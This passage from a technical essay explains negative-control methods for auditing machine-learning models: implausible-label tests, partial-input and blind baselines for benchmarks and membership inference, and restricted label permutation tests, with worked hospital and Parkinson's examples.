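An analyst can test the simpler explanation by predicting the label from patients' recorded characteristics and comparing the result with the network's. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, did this with networks trained to tell whether American patients had public or private health insurance, a label that seems equally invisible. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had already reported an AUC of 0.70 for predicting insurance, but suggested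 that the network might be using age. Age helps predict insurance because Americans generally qualify for public insurance at 65.

Chen and colleagues therefore kept only patients under 65 and X-rays whose reports recorded no disease or medical devices. Their best network still reached an AUC of 0.70 on one American collection (36,255 images) and 0.68 on another (6,261 images). On the larger collection, networks trained on random labels scored 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51. The study reports only one random-label run for each of three architectures, not a full reference distribution, and it randomised labels by image rather than by patient. But with 3,628 test images, the standard error of a chance-level AUC would be about 0.01 if the images were independent. Repeated images of the same patients would increase that error, though hardly enough to explain 0.70.

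A model given only age, sex and race reached 0.59, well below the image network. But the comparison favors the image network, because Chen and colleagues divided age into just three bands, while a network may be able to estimate it much more finely from the image. Their test for race is more convincing, as a network trained only on white patients in the larger collection still reached 0.695.

They suggest that the remaining signal probably comes from the patients' bodies, shaped by nutrition, stress and illness, partly because the result was strongest in a collection from a single site. But one site can have many scanners and departments, and the study mixed two types of frontal view, one of which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. Insurance type also has a more direct link to health, because Medicare, one of the two public programmes, covers people under 65 mainly if they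 are disabled. Insurance type is therefore a doubtful negative control even among patients with normal X-rays.

### From the dataset to the diagnostic model

Even with a perfect negative-control label, the network that predicts beer drinking is separate from the one that diagnoses arthritis. Its success is evidence about the images and the training procedure, but a diagnostic network trained on the same images may or may not use the same cue. Hill and colleagues themselves write, according to Health Imaging, that learning to spot a variable "merely establishes potential" for a model trained on another task.

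In the two-hospital example, suppose that 70% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B drink beer, and that a network trained to predict beer drinking can detect only the hospital. Its AUC is 0.70 whether the diagnostic model in use is Model 2, which responds only to the disease, or Model 3, which adds a bonus for hospital A.

One way to connect the two networks is to run both on the same test patients and correlate their scores separately among the ill and the healthy. In both groups, the beer scores have a correlation of 0.51 with Model 3's scores and zero with Model 2's. Separating patients by diagnosis is essential because A has both more illness and more beer drinkers, so over all 2,000 patients even Model 2's scores have a correlation of 0.21 with the beer scores.

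This extra step has its own weaknesses. Two people with the same diagnosis can have very different degrees of arthritis. If older people have worse joints and drink less beer, both networks may respond to the state of the joint, and their scores will correlate even though the diagnostic network is working correctly. Comparing patients with similar severity would reduce this problem. A correlation near zero is not conclusive either, because the beer network may rely on sex while the diagnostic network relies on the scanner. If the records include the suspected confounder, it is better to test the diagnostic scores against it directly, so the beer network is most useful for confounders that nobody recorded.

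### Guessing which dataset an image came from

A related test in computer vision uses the dataset an image belongs to as the label. If several datasets were random samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a new image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. It identified the correct dataset for 39% of test images, against 8% by chance. When they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier for five datasets was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

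Newer datasets are far larger and more varied, but newer networks are better at telling them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three large collections of internet images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty volunteers with backgrounds in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the same task.

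To check that the network had found real differences, Liu and He repeated the task with three random subsets of YFCC. Nothing distinguished these subsets, so the control is equivalent to training on shuffled labels. With up to 1,000 images per subset, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images by memorising them. With 100,000, training failed. Accuracy on held-out images was about 33% even when training accuracy was perfect. The control rules out memorisation as an explanation for the 84.7% and shows why only held-out accuracy counts in any test with an implausible label.

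The control does not reveal what distinguishes the real datasets. Liu and He thought that low-level traces such as compression were not the main cue, because accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they added noise, blurred the images or distorted the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to a cue that these changes would not necessarily remove. Original image sizes differ between the datasets, so shrinking every image to one size leaves different traces.

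They tested this by giving trained networks artificial textures with no recognisable content. When 1,000 textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the three networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When another 1,000 were 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, the networks each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Chance would give about 333 in each case. This is good evidence that the networks rely on image size, since the textures contain little else that could identify a dataset.

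Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the datasets differ little in content. They grouped images by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and the groups matched the three datasets for only 47% of images. But such grouping follows the largest divisions among images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller differences between datasets. A simple classifier trained on the same features reached 67% accuracy, so some of the difference between the datasets may be in their content.

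Medical collections are even easier to tell apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the images the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs, covered the top corners where labels often appear, and kept each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Their best network identified the collection with 99.28% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Given only thin outlines of the organs and bones, it reached 88.6%. Differences in body shape, posture or the software that drew the outlines could explain that second figure, but scanner texture cannot explain it directly.

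Combining collections with different rates of disease is risky because the source of an image then predicts the diagnosis. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) used a three-way source classifier to help explain why adding outside data had harmed a screening model. If a classifier can identify an image's source, the screening model may have used the source as a shortcut, but the outside data could also have harmed the model for other reasons, such as different patients or inconsistent labels.

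The same check can prevent false conclusions about language models. To find out whether a model saw a benchmark during training, an auditor may compare its internal activations on suspect texts with those on texts it cannot have seen. *Excess Separability* (2026) first trains a classifier with no access to the model to tell the two sets of texts apart. On WikiMIA, a standard test set for this task, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Any difference in the activations could therefore reflect a difference between the texts, so the method cannot determine whether the model saw them. On two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%, close to chance, so the comparison could go ahead. The activations showed no sign of training exposure in two small models that had seen the corpus about once. Earlier research had also found such exposure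 nearly undetectable, so this result is reassuring about false alarms but does not show that the method can detect exposure when it is detectable.

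## Taking the relevant evidence out of the input

The second way to adapt negative controls to trained models is to keep the label and change the input. The analyst deletes the part that should carry the answer, such as the lungs on a chest X-ray, and checks whether a model can still predict the label. The remaining input serves as a negative-control exposure. NLP researchers usually call this test a partial-input baseline.

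### Retraining or reusing the model

In one version, described by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, the analyst chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it on the reduced test set. If X′ is what remains of the input, the null hypothesis is Y ⟂ X′, and the analyst can test it by shuffling labels as in the beer experiment. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the data contain a shortcut, but it is only indirect evidence about a model trained on complete inputs.

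The other version gives the depleted inputs to the finished model without retraining. This tests the model itself, but on inputs unlike those in its training data.

Suppose someone blacks out the diseased organ on every scan from hospitals A and B but leaves the hospital's marker visible. A network retrained on these scans can learn to recognise the hospital and reach an AUC of 0.80, whichever of the three models is in use. Without retraining, Model 2's AUC falls to 0.50 if it gives every masked scan the same score, while Model 3 still adds its bonus at A and has an AUC of 0.80. But neither model was trained on scans with black squares. If Model 2 reacted more strongly to the square on the brighter scans from one hospital, its AUC would move away from 0.50 even though it ignores the hospital on ordinary scans.

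In both versions, the deletion must remove all the legitimate evidence and leave the confounder in place. Neither requirement is easy to guarantee with medical images.

### X-rays without lungs and skin images without lesions

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on one public collection of covid-19 X-rays and took their healthy or pneumonia images from other collections. A network could therefore get the diagnosis right by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested this with the 144 covid-19 images then available and three other collections. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central 300 × 300 square, which hid most of the lungs. A network retrained on the masked images still separated the covid-19 collection from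 each of the others, with AUCs of 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99. One team had reported 98% accuracy using images from two of these collections, and it is unclear how much of that accuracy depended on the lungs.

Maguolo and Nanni then looked for a fairer protocol. They left each of the other collections out of training in turn and used it as the source of non-covid test images. With the lungs masked, an AUC of 0.50 would mean that the rest of the image did not help the network separate the classes, but they got 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36. The 0.36 is as far from chance as 0.64 and is just as bad a sign. It came from a collection of children's X-rays, and the network tended to label anything unlike its non-covid training images as covid-19.

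Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the evidence in stages from two collections of skin images used to train melanoma detectors. They blacked out the lesion, then covered its outline with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 of the image's 299 × 299 pixels. The retrained network's AUC fell, but even at the last stage it stayed above 0.67, the AUC that 157 dermatologists had achieved on complete images. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested the network on entirely black images and got an AUC of 0.50.

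The comparison with dermatologists means little for Atlas, the smaller collection, because the dermatologists judged 100 images from the other collection. Atlas is a teaching collection with many textbook cases, and a standard checklist of visible features reaches an AUC of 0.92 on it. The gap between the network's AUC and 0.50 is better evidence of a shortcut, but some of that gap may come from the lesions. The researchers used a larger rectangle when a lesion was too big for the standard one, and melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles, so the size of the mask could hint at the diagnosis. Training a network on the masks alone would show how much of the gap they could explain.

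Deleting everything except the lungs is a common remedy for shortcuts at the edge of an X-ray, but some confounders, such as contrast and sharpness, affect the whole image. Both depend on the X-ray machine and its settings. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect each property using only normal X-rays taken before the pandemic. As a negative control, they applied the detectors to images from one health system, where covid-positive and covid-negative cases came from the same hospitals and months, and got AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56. As a positive control, they altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and the detectors separated the groups perfectly.

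On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness and contrast detectors separated COVID-19 cases from the rest with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. A network trained on the single health system's data scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside collections.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

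Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The label describes how the sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

Models often beat chance even when the relevant evidence is removed from the input. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis that it entailed, one that contradicted it and one that was neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the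 two test sets of a more varied dataset, MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. The workers had relied on a few habits, such as adding a word like "nobody" to write a contradiction or replacing "dog" with "animal" to write an entailment.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model did better than always predicting the most common label on six of them, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). The problem remains when a language model replaces the crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

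Gururangan and colleagues also asked whether models that read both sentences used these cues. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the hard examples may be harder for other reasons. For example, a contradiction without an obvious signal word can be subtler. A model that gets 72.7% of the hard examples right must also be using the premise substantially.

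### What failed and successful baselines leave open

A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI. If the premise contained the code word A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. If the premise contained C or E, the same three words stood for different labels. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, so the code word in one sentence alone did not help predict the label, but a model that saw both could predict it without understanding either sentence.

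Feng and colleagues found a weaker version of this in the real data. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. The noun "camera" helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, presumably because people in photo captions usually smile at cameras. Adding back small pieces of the input can reveal some joint cues, but nobody can list all the possible ones in advance.

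A baseline's success also doesn't show that the full model uses the same cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the models to students learning from worksheets that happen to contain giveaways. A student who sees only part of each question must rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the whole question may learn the subject.

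In their follow-up test, they kept the cue and changed the evidence. They rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI examples that simple classifiers had got right, so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the edit moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give its old answer, which was now wrong.

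The full model was right on at least 76% of the edited examples for five of the six label changes, but on only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The average was 73%, compared with 91% on the original test set. So the model uses the premise, but the drop may mean that the hypothesis still influences it too much, or that the edited examples are harder. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied such tests to more tasks and datasets and found that full models sometimes rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

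### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice exams for language models have a similar weakness, because the correct option can differ from the wrong ones in style or content. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, whose makers had used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it scored 83%, where chance is 50%.

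Removing the questions that fail one baseline does not guarantee that the rest will pass another. Other researchers had created GoldenSwag by removing problematic questions from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, after showing that models could answer many of them when prompted with only the options. Prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag, but a model trained on the options alone scored 93%, up from 87% on HellaSwag.

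Whether a model was prompted or trained also affects how to interpret its score. On MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 23% when prompted with only the options and 41% after training. The first score measures how much this model exploited the options when it saw nothing else, while the second measures how much a model could learn to exploit them. Neither score measures what the model does when it can read the question.

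A model can also succeed without the question by means other than a statistical trick. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested twelve models on four medical benchmarks, the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from their four options. A model may therefore infer the question and answer it from medical knowledge, or it may have seen the question in training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that letting models reason before answering improved accuracy more on complete questions than on the options alone, which suggests that the gain from reasoning comes mostly from using the question.

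A better test of the finished model keeps the input in the same form as in training. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a control that pairs each question with the options of another question. A model that depends on the question should fall to chance, whereas one that relies on the options will still tend to pick the option that was correct for their original question. The mismatch between question and options is itself unusual, though.

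Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options from multiple-choice questions and having a second model compare the free answer with the reference answer. The options can then no longer provide clues, but a fall in accuracy does not measure how much a model had exploited them, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one, even for a model that takes no shortcuts.

### Answering image questions without the image

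Models that accept both images and text often do well on visual benchmarks even when the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks of image and video questions. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They often described details of images they had not been given.

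These percentages overstate the problem because they are not corrected for guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and above that baseline the model kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%. The distortion is larger for VQA-RAD, whose radiology questions have yes-or-no answers, since a model that scored 80% with the images could keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

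The result also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. The instruction might also make the model more cautious. In either case, removing only the questions that a model answers correctly when told to guess will leave some exploitable questions in the benchmark.

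The same study includes the retraining version of the test. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the text of 572,952 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and options evidently contain strong clues, whether or not the leading models used them.

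Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate patterns in a benchmark from knowledge a model already has. They split the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every part. The model's gain over its score before training estimates how much it can learn from patterns in the benchmark.

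On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, the text-only score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, which has university exam questions with images, the score went from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. This success therefore probably comes mostly from prior knowledge, which is a different fault in a test of vision from a skewed answer key.

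Brown and colleagues also show how such patterns affect a model trained normally. They trained a video model on 10,000 questions written from the same templates as VSI-Bench, using videos of other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when it was given the video and by 18.8 points when it was not, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not depend on the video.

Both teams tried to repair benchmarks by removing questions. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 77% of MicroVQA. If the three models had guessed independently at random among five options, the rule would still have removed 49%. The rule also keeps only questions that all three models failed without the image, which biases their scores on the remainder downwards. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the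 remaining questions, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench with filters based on answer statistics, the gap between their trained model's scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. They used a better control, removing the same number of questions at random, which left the gap at 12.4 points on average.

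Comparisons of this kind cannot show how a model reached a particular answer when the image was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not show whether the model used the image. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image and found in it what the text already suggested.

### Blind baselines for membership inference

Membership inference methods try to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. Researchers evaluate them on some items that were in the training data (members) and some that were not. The relevant evidence is the model's behaviour, so the negative control is a classifier that never queries the model, like the one *Excess Separability* trained on WikiMIA.

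In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such classifiers for eight published test sets. All eight classifiers beat the best published method, some by a negligible margin. The table shows results for five of the test sets. Except for BookMIA, the figures are the percentage of members detected at a false-positive rate of 5% (WikiMIA) or 1% (the others).

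| Test set | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (AUC) | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The usual cause is a difference in date. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues detected 52.3% of the members by checking only whether the latest date in the text was before 2023. A classifier based on word counts did much better.

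Matching the dates does not necessarily help. The members and non-members in the Gutenberg test set were all published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its website later, after it had changed details of the file header, such as a link's ending from ".htm" to ".html". Without the header, the blind classifier detected 16.6% of the members, still far above chance but slightly below the best published method.

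The published methods may still detect membership, since a method that queries the model may use different evidence from the blind classifier, as with hypothesis-only baselines. But these test sets cannot establish that it does. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random into training and test sets, as with the Pile, so that members and non-members differ only by chance.

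*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended the blind test to images. On VL-MIA-Flickr, simple image statistics gave an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.942 for the best published method. On LAION-MI, the same statistics detected only 1.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Emelyanov and colleagues judged that dataset mostly unaffected. Yet Das and colleagues had detected 8.9% from the captions. A blind test of the images cannot rule out confounding in a dataset whose captions differ between members and non-members, which is the problem Feng and colleagues described.

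Sometimes a random split is impossible because the training data are already fixed. For such cases, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, keep the detection procedure the same but swap in a model trained on other data. They tested whether a given table was in the training data of models that make predictions from tables. Their detector queries the model with altered versions of each table and learns which responses are typical of tables in the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on SAP-RPT-1-OSS, and still reached 0.69 on the substitute model, which had not trained on any of the tables. Without this control, an auditor might have taken an AUC of 0.69 as evidence that the tables were in the training data.

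Wahdany and colleagues treat the excess over the blind result as the real signal. That excess was about 0.3 for SAP-RPT-1-OSS with all three classifiers they tried. For a second model, TabDPT, it was 0.08 with one classifier and −0.01 with another, so the evidence of membership is much weaker there.

The excess is a clean measure only if both models would respond the same way to tables that neither had seen. That is doubtful here, because SAP-RPT-1-OSS was trained on real tables and the substitute on artificial ones. A model trained on real tables might be more sensitive to the differences between member and non-member tables, even if it had seen none of those tables. A substitute trained on other real tables would be a stronger control.

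## Shuffling labels within groups

A permutation test removes the legitimate signal by shuffling the labels instead of changing the input. The conclusions it supports depend on which patients' diagnoses are shuffled together. If diagnoses are shuffled across all patients, a good result on the real labels shows only that the model has found something that predicts them. Shuffling only within each hospital preserves the hospital's number of ill patients, so a model that has learned only to identify the hospital does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

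### The permutation p-value

As with implausible labels such as beer drinking, the analyst compares the result on the real labels with the results of B shuffles. The shuffled results form the null distribution, which is the spread of results expected if the null hypothesis is true. If k of them are at least as good as the real result, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B). Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why many programs are wrong to report k/B instead. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real result is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 shuffles, k/B is at most 0.05 when k is 0 or 1. This happens 2 times in 21, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 9.5%.

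With 1,000 shuffles, the false positive rate is 5.1% instead of 5%. The difference is harmless for a single test but not for many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can make a zero insignificant. An auditor who checks a model against hundreds of possible confounders could get false positives in the same way.

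The claim that every place in the ranking is equally likely depends on exchangeability. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, state the condition: under the null hypothesis, applying any allowed shuffle to the data must leave the joint distribution of the test statistics unchanged. Their proof also requires the allowed shuffles to form a mathematical group. Leaving the labels alone must count as an allowed shuffle, an allowed shuffle must reverse each one, and applying two in a row must give the same result as a single allowed shuffle.

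Shuffles within hospitals meet these requirements, but some plausible schemes do not. For example, an analyst might keep only "balanced" shuffles, which give exactly half of each class the opposite label, to make the shuffled labels unrelated to the real ones. That set excludes the real labelling, and Hemerik and Goeman cite research showing that using only balanced shuffles produces too many false positives.

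### Free and restricted shuffles

In a free shuffle, any two cases may swap labels. This breaks the label's link to both the input and the confounder. For the 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients at hospitals A and B, the resulting AUCs have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.013. The three models' real AUCs of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.84 are all far higher. A free shuffle can therefore rule out luck, but it cannot distinguish Model 1, which detects only the hospital, from the two models that detect the disease.

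In a restricted shuffle, only cases with the same value of the confounder may swap labels. Hospital A still has 800 patients labelled ill and hospital B still has 200, so the label is as strongly associated with the hospital as before. The scans don't change, so they still reveal the hospital. The shuffle breaks only the association between scan and label among patients at the same hospital. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) uses such shuffles within sexes and within scanning sites for models that make predictions from brain images.

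Model 1 gives everyone at a hospital the same score, so a restricted shuffle cannot change its AUC. All the shuffled results equal 0.80, and the p-value is 1. Models 2 and 3 both beat all their shuffled results by a wide margin and get the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.001 with 999 shuffles. The test correctly separates Model 1, which uses only the hospital, from Models 2 and 3, which use other information. It does not separate Model 2 from Model 3 because both violate the full confounder null. Testing the partial null requires a different shuffle, which moves the confounder among cases with the same label, as in Spisak's partial confounder test.

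A restricted shuffle also needs groups that contain both labels. If hospital A had treated all the ill patients and B all the healthy ones, shuffling within hospitals would leave every label unchanged, and the p-value would be 1 however good the model was. Controlling for several confounders makes the problem worse, because the analyst has to shuffle within every combination of hospital, sex and age, and many combinations may contain only a few people.

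### Refitting the model or keeping its predictions

The analyst can keep the model's predictions and shuffle only the test labels, or shuffle the training labels too and train a new model each time. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) describe the difference for shuffles that aren't restricted to groups, in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*. Keeping the predictions fixed tests whether this particular classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether the training procedure can produce any classifier that does. Ramdas et al. prefer retraining, but their aim was to find out whether two sets of data differ, not to audit a finished model.

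Restricted shuffles also test different null hypotheses depending on whether the model is refitted. With fixed predictions, the null hypothesis is the full confounder null, Ŷ ⟂ Y | C. With refitting, it is X ⟂ Y | C, meaning that the input contains no information about the label beyond what the confounder explains. A model could fail to use a signal that is present in the input, so an auditor testing one model should keep its predictions fixed.

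Some researchers compromise by refitting only the last step. In one of its analyses, *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) extracted features from the brain images once, then refitted a simple classifier on each set of shuffled labels. The results varied less than with full refitting, because the shuffled labels could no longer affect the features. This shortcut is safe if the features come from a network that never saw the labels under test. If the network learned its features from the real labels of the same cases, the real run has an advantage over the shuffled runs, and the p-value will be too small.

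Fully refitting a large model for every shuffle is impractical. Ramdas and colleagues note that people usually run hundreds or thousands of shuffles. A small classifier that trains in seconds can easily be refitted that many times. For a network that takes one day to train on one processor, 999 shuffles would take 2.7 years of processor time. For a language model that cost $100 million to train, even the 19 shuffles needed to reach a p-value of 0.05 would cost $1.9 billion.

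Money is not the only obstacle for language models. They learn mostly from general text, where the answers to a future test question are not a separate column of labels that someone could shuffle, and outside auditors rarely have the text anyway. With fixed predictions, an auditor runs the model once on the test set and can then shuffle the labels thousands of times in seconds. (Tests that shuffle the order of a benchmark's questions also need only the finished model.)

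A test that uses fixed predictions is unreliable if the model memorised the test answers during training. The predictions will then match the real labels and not the shuffled ones, so the test will reject the null hypothesis even though the model has learned nothing general.

### The Parkinson's phone study

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, tried to get more than a p-value from restricted shuffles. They reasoned that a model trained on labels shuffled within confounder groups can no longer learn the disease. If it still beats chance, the excess should measure how much it learns from the confounder. Their algorithm uses refitting:

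1. Divide the inputs, labels and confounder values into a training set and a test set.
2. Shuffle the labels within each level of the confounder, separately in the two sets.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled training labels and measure its performance on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times to obtain the restricted null distribution.

They then estimate what the model would have scored without the confounder. Let m be the observed performance, a and s the mean and standard deviation of the restricted null distribution, and a₀ and s₀ those of the free one. The corrected performance is

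m′ = (m − a)(s₀/s) + a₀

In other words, a result that lies three standard deviations above the restricted null mean becomes one that lies three standard deviations above chance.

The data came from a phone app that recorded people walking for 30 seconds. The training set had 658 cases of Parkinson's disease and 2,144 controls, and the test set had 331 cases and 1,255 controls. The people with Parkinson's were generally older than the controls and more likely to be women, so the researchers shuffled labels within six groups defined by sex and three age bands.

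A logistic regression and a random forest both had AUCs above 0.81. Their restricted null distributions were centred near 0.70, and the corrected AUCs were about 0.66. This suggests that age and sex explained a large part of the apparent performance. A test of whether the centre differed from 0.50 gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

The researchers also used the method to check two remedies. Matching cases and controls by age band and sex returned the centre of the restricted null to about 0.50. Giving more weight to people whose diagnosis was unusual for their age and sex moved the centre towards 0.50, but it remained significantly above it. The weights came from a formula that fit the data poorly, so the weighted groups were still unbalanced.

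The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides a continuous confounder such as age. The centre of the restricted null was much lower with two age bands (18 to 58 and 59 to 99) than with three, which means that two bands left much of the confounding undetected. Using four bands raised the centre slightly more, and using five made no further difference.

Coarse age bands hide confounding because the shuffle also breaks the association between age and disease inside each band. Suppose a test set has 500 people in each of four age groups, with illness rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a model scores people by age group alone. Its AUC is 0.75. Every shuffle within the four groups also gives 0.75, so the p-value is 1, as it should be. If the analyst merges the groups into two bands, the null distribution has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of only 0.005. The confounding then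 looks smaller than it is, and the invalid p-value makes the model's 0.75 look like overwhelming evidence that it has learned something besides age.

### The 2019 correction

A year later, Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that the centre of the restricted null does not measure confounding alone. Let Y* be the label after a restricted shuffle. For a confounder with two values, the average covariance between the input and the shuffled label is

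E[Cov(X, Y*)] = Cov(X, C) Cov(Y, C) / Var(C)

The problem is Cov(X, C), which includes both the direct route from the confounder to the input and the indirect route through the disease.

In a linear model with standardised variables, let c be the direct effect of the confounder on the input, d the effect of the disease on the input, and r the correlation between confounder and disease. The total association between input and label is d + cr, of which cr is due to confounding. The restricted null is centred at cr + dr², so it overstates confounding by dr², which is real disease signal. In one of the researchers' simulations, the confounder had no direct effect on the input (c = 0). Their settings imply a d of 0.63 and an r of 0.35, so the restricted null is centred at about 0.08 when the true amount of confounding is zero.

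The same thing happens with Model 2, which ignores the hospital. After a restricted shuffle, 80% of the patients with the label "ill" are at A, where 80% of patients really are ill, and the other 20% are at B, where 20% are. So 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the patients with the label "ill" really are ill, compared with 32% of those with the label "healthy". A model that detects only the disease will therefore still beat chance on the shuffled labels. With fixed predictions, the centre of its restricted null is

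0.5 + (0.68 − 0.32) × (0.70 − 0.50) ≈ 0.57

Refitting would not solve this. A model trained on the shuffled labels could still learn to predict them from signs of disease, because those signs and positive labels are both more common at A.

| | Observed AUC | Centre of restricted null | Corrected AUC | Within-site AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (hospital) | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Model 2 (disease) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
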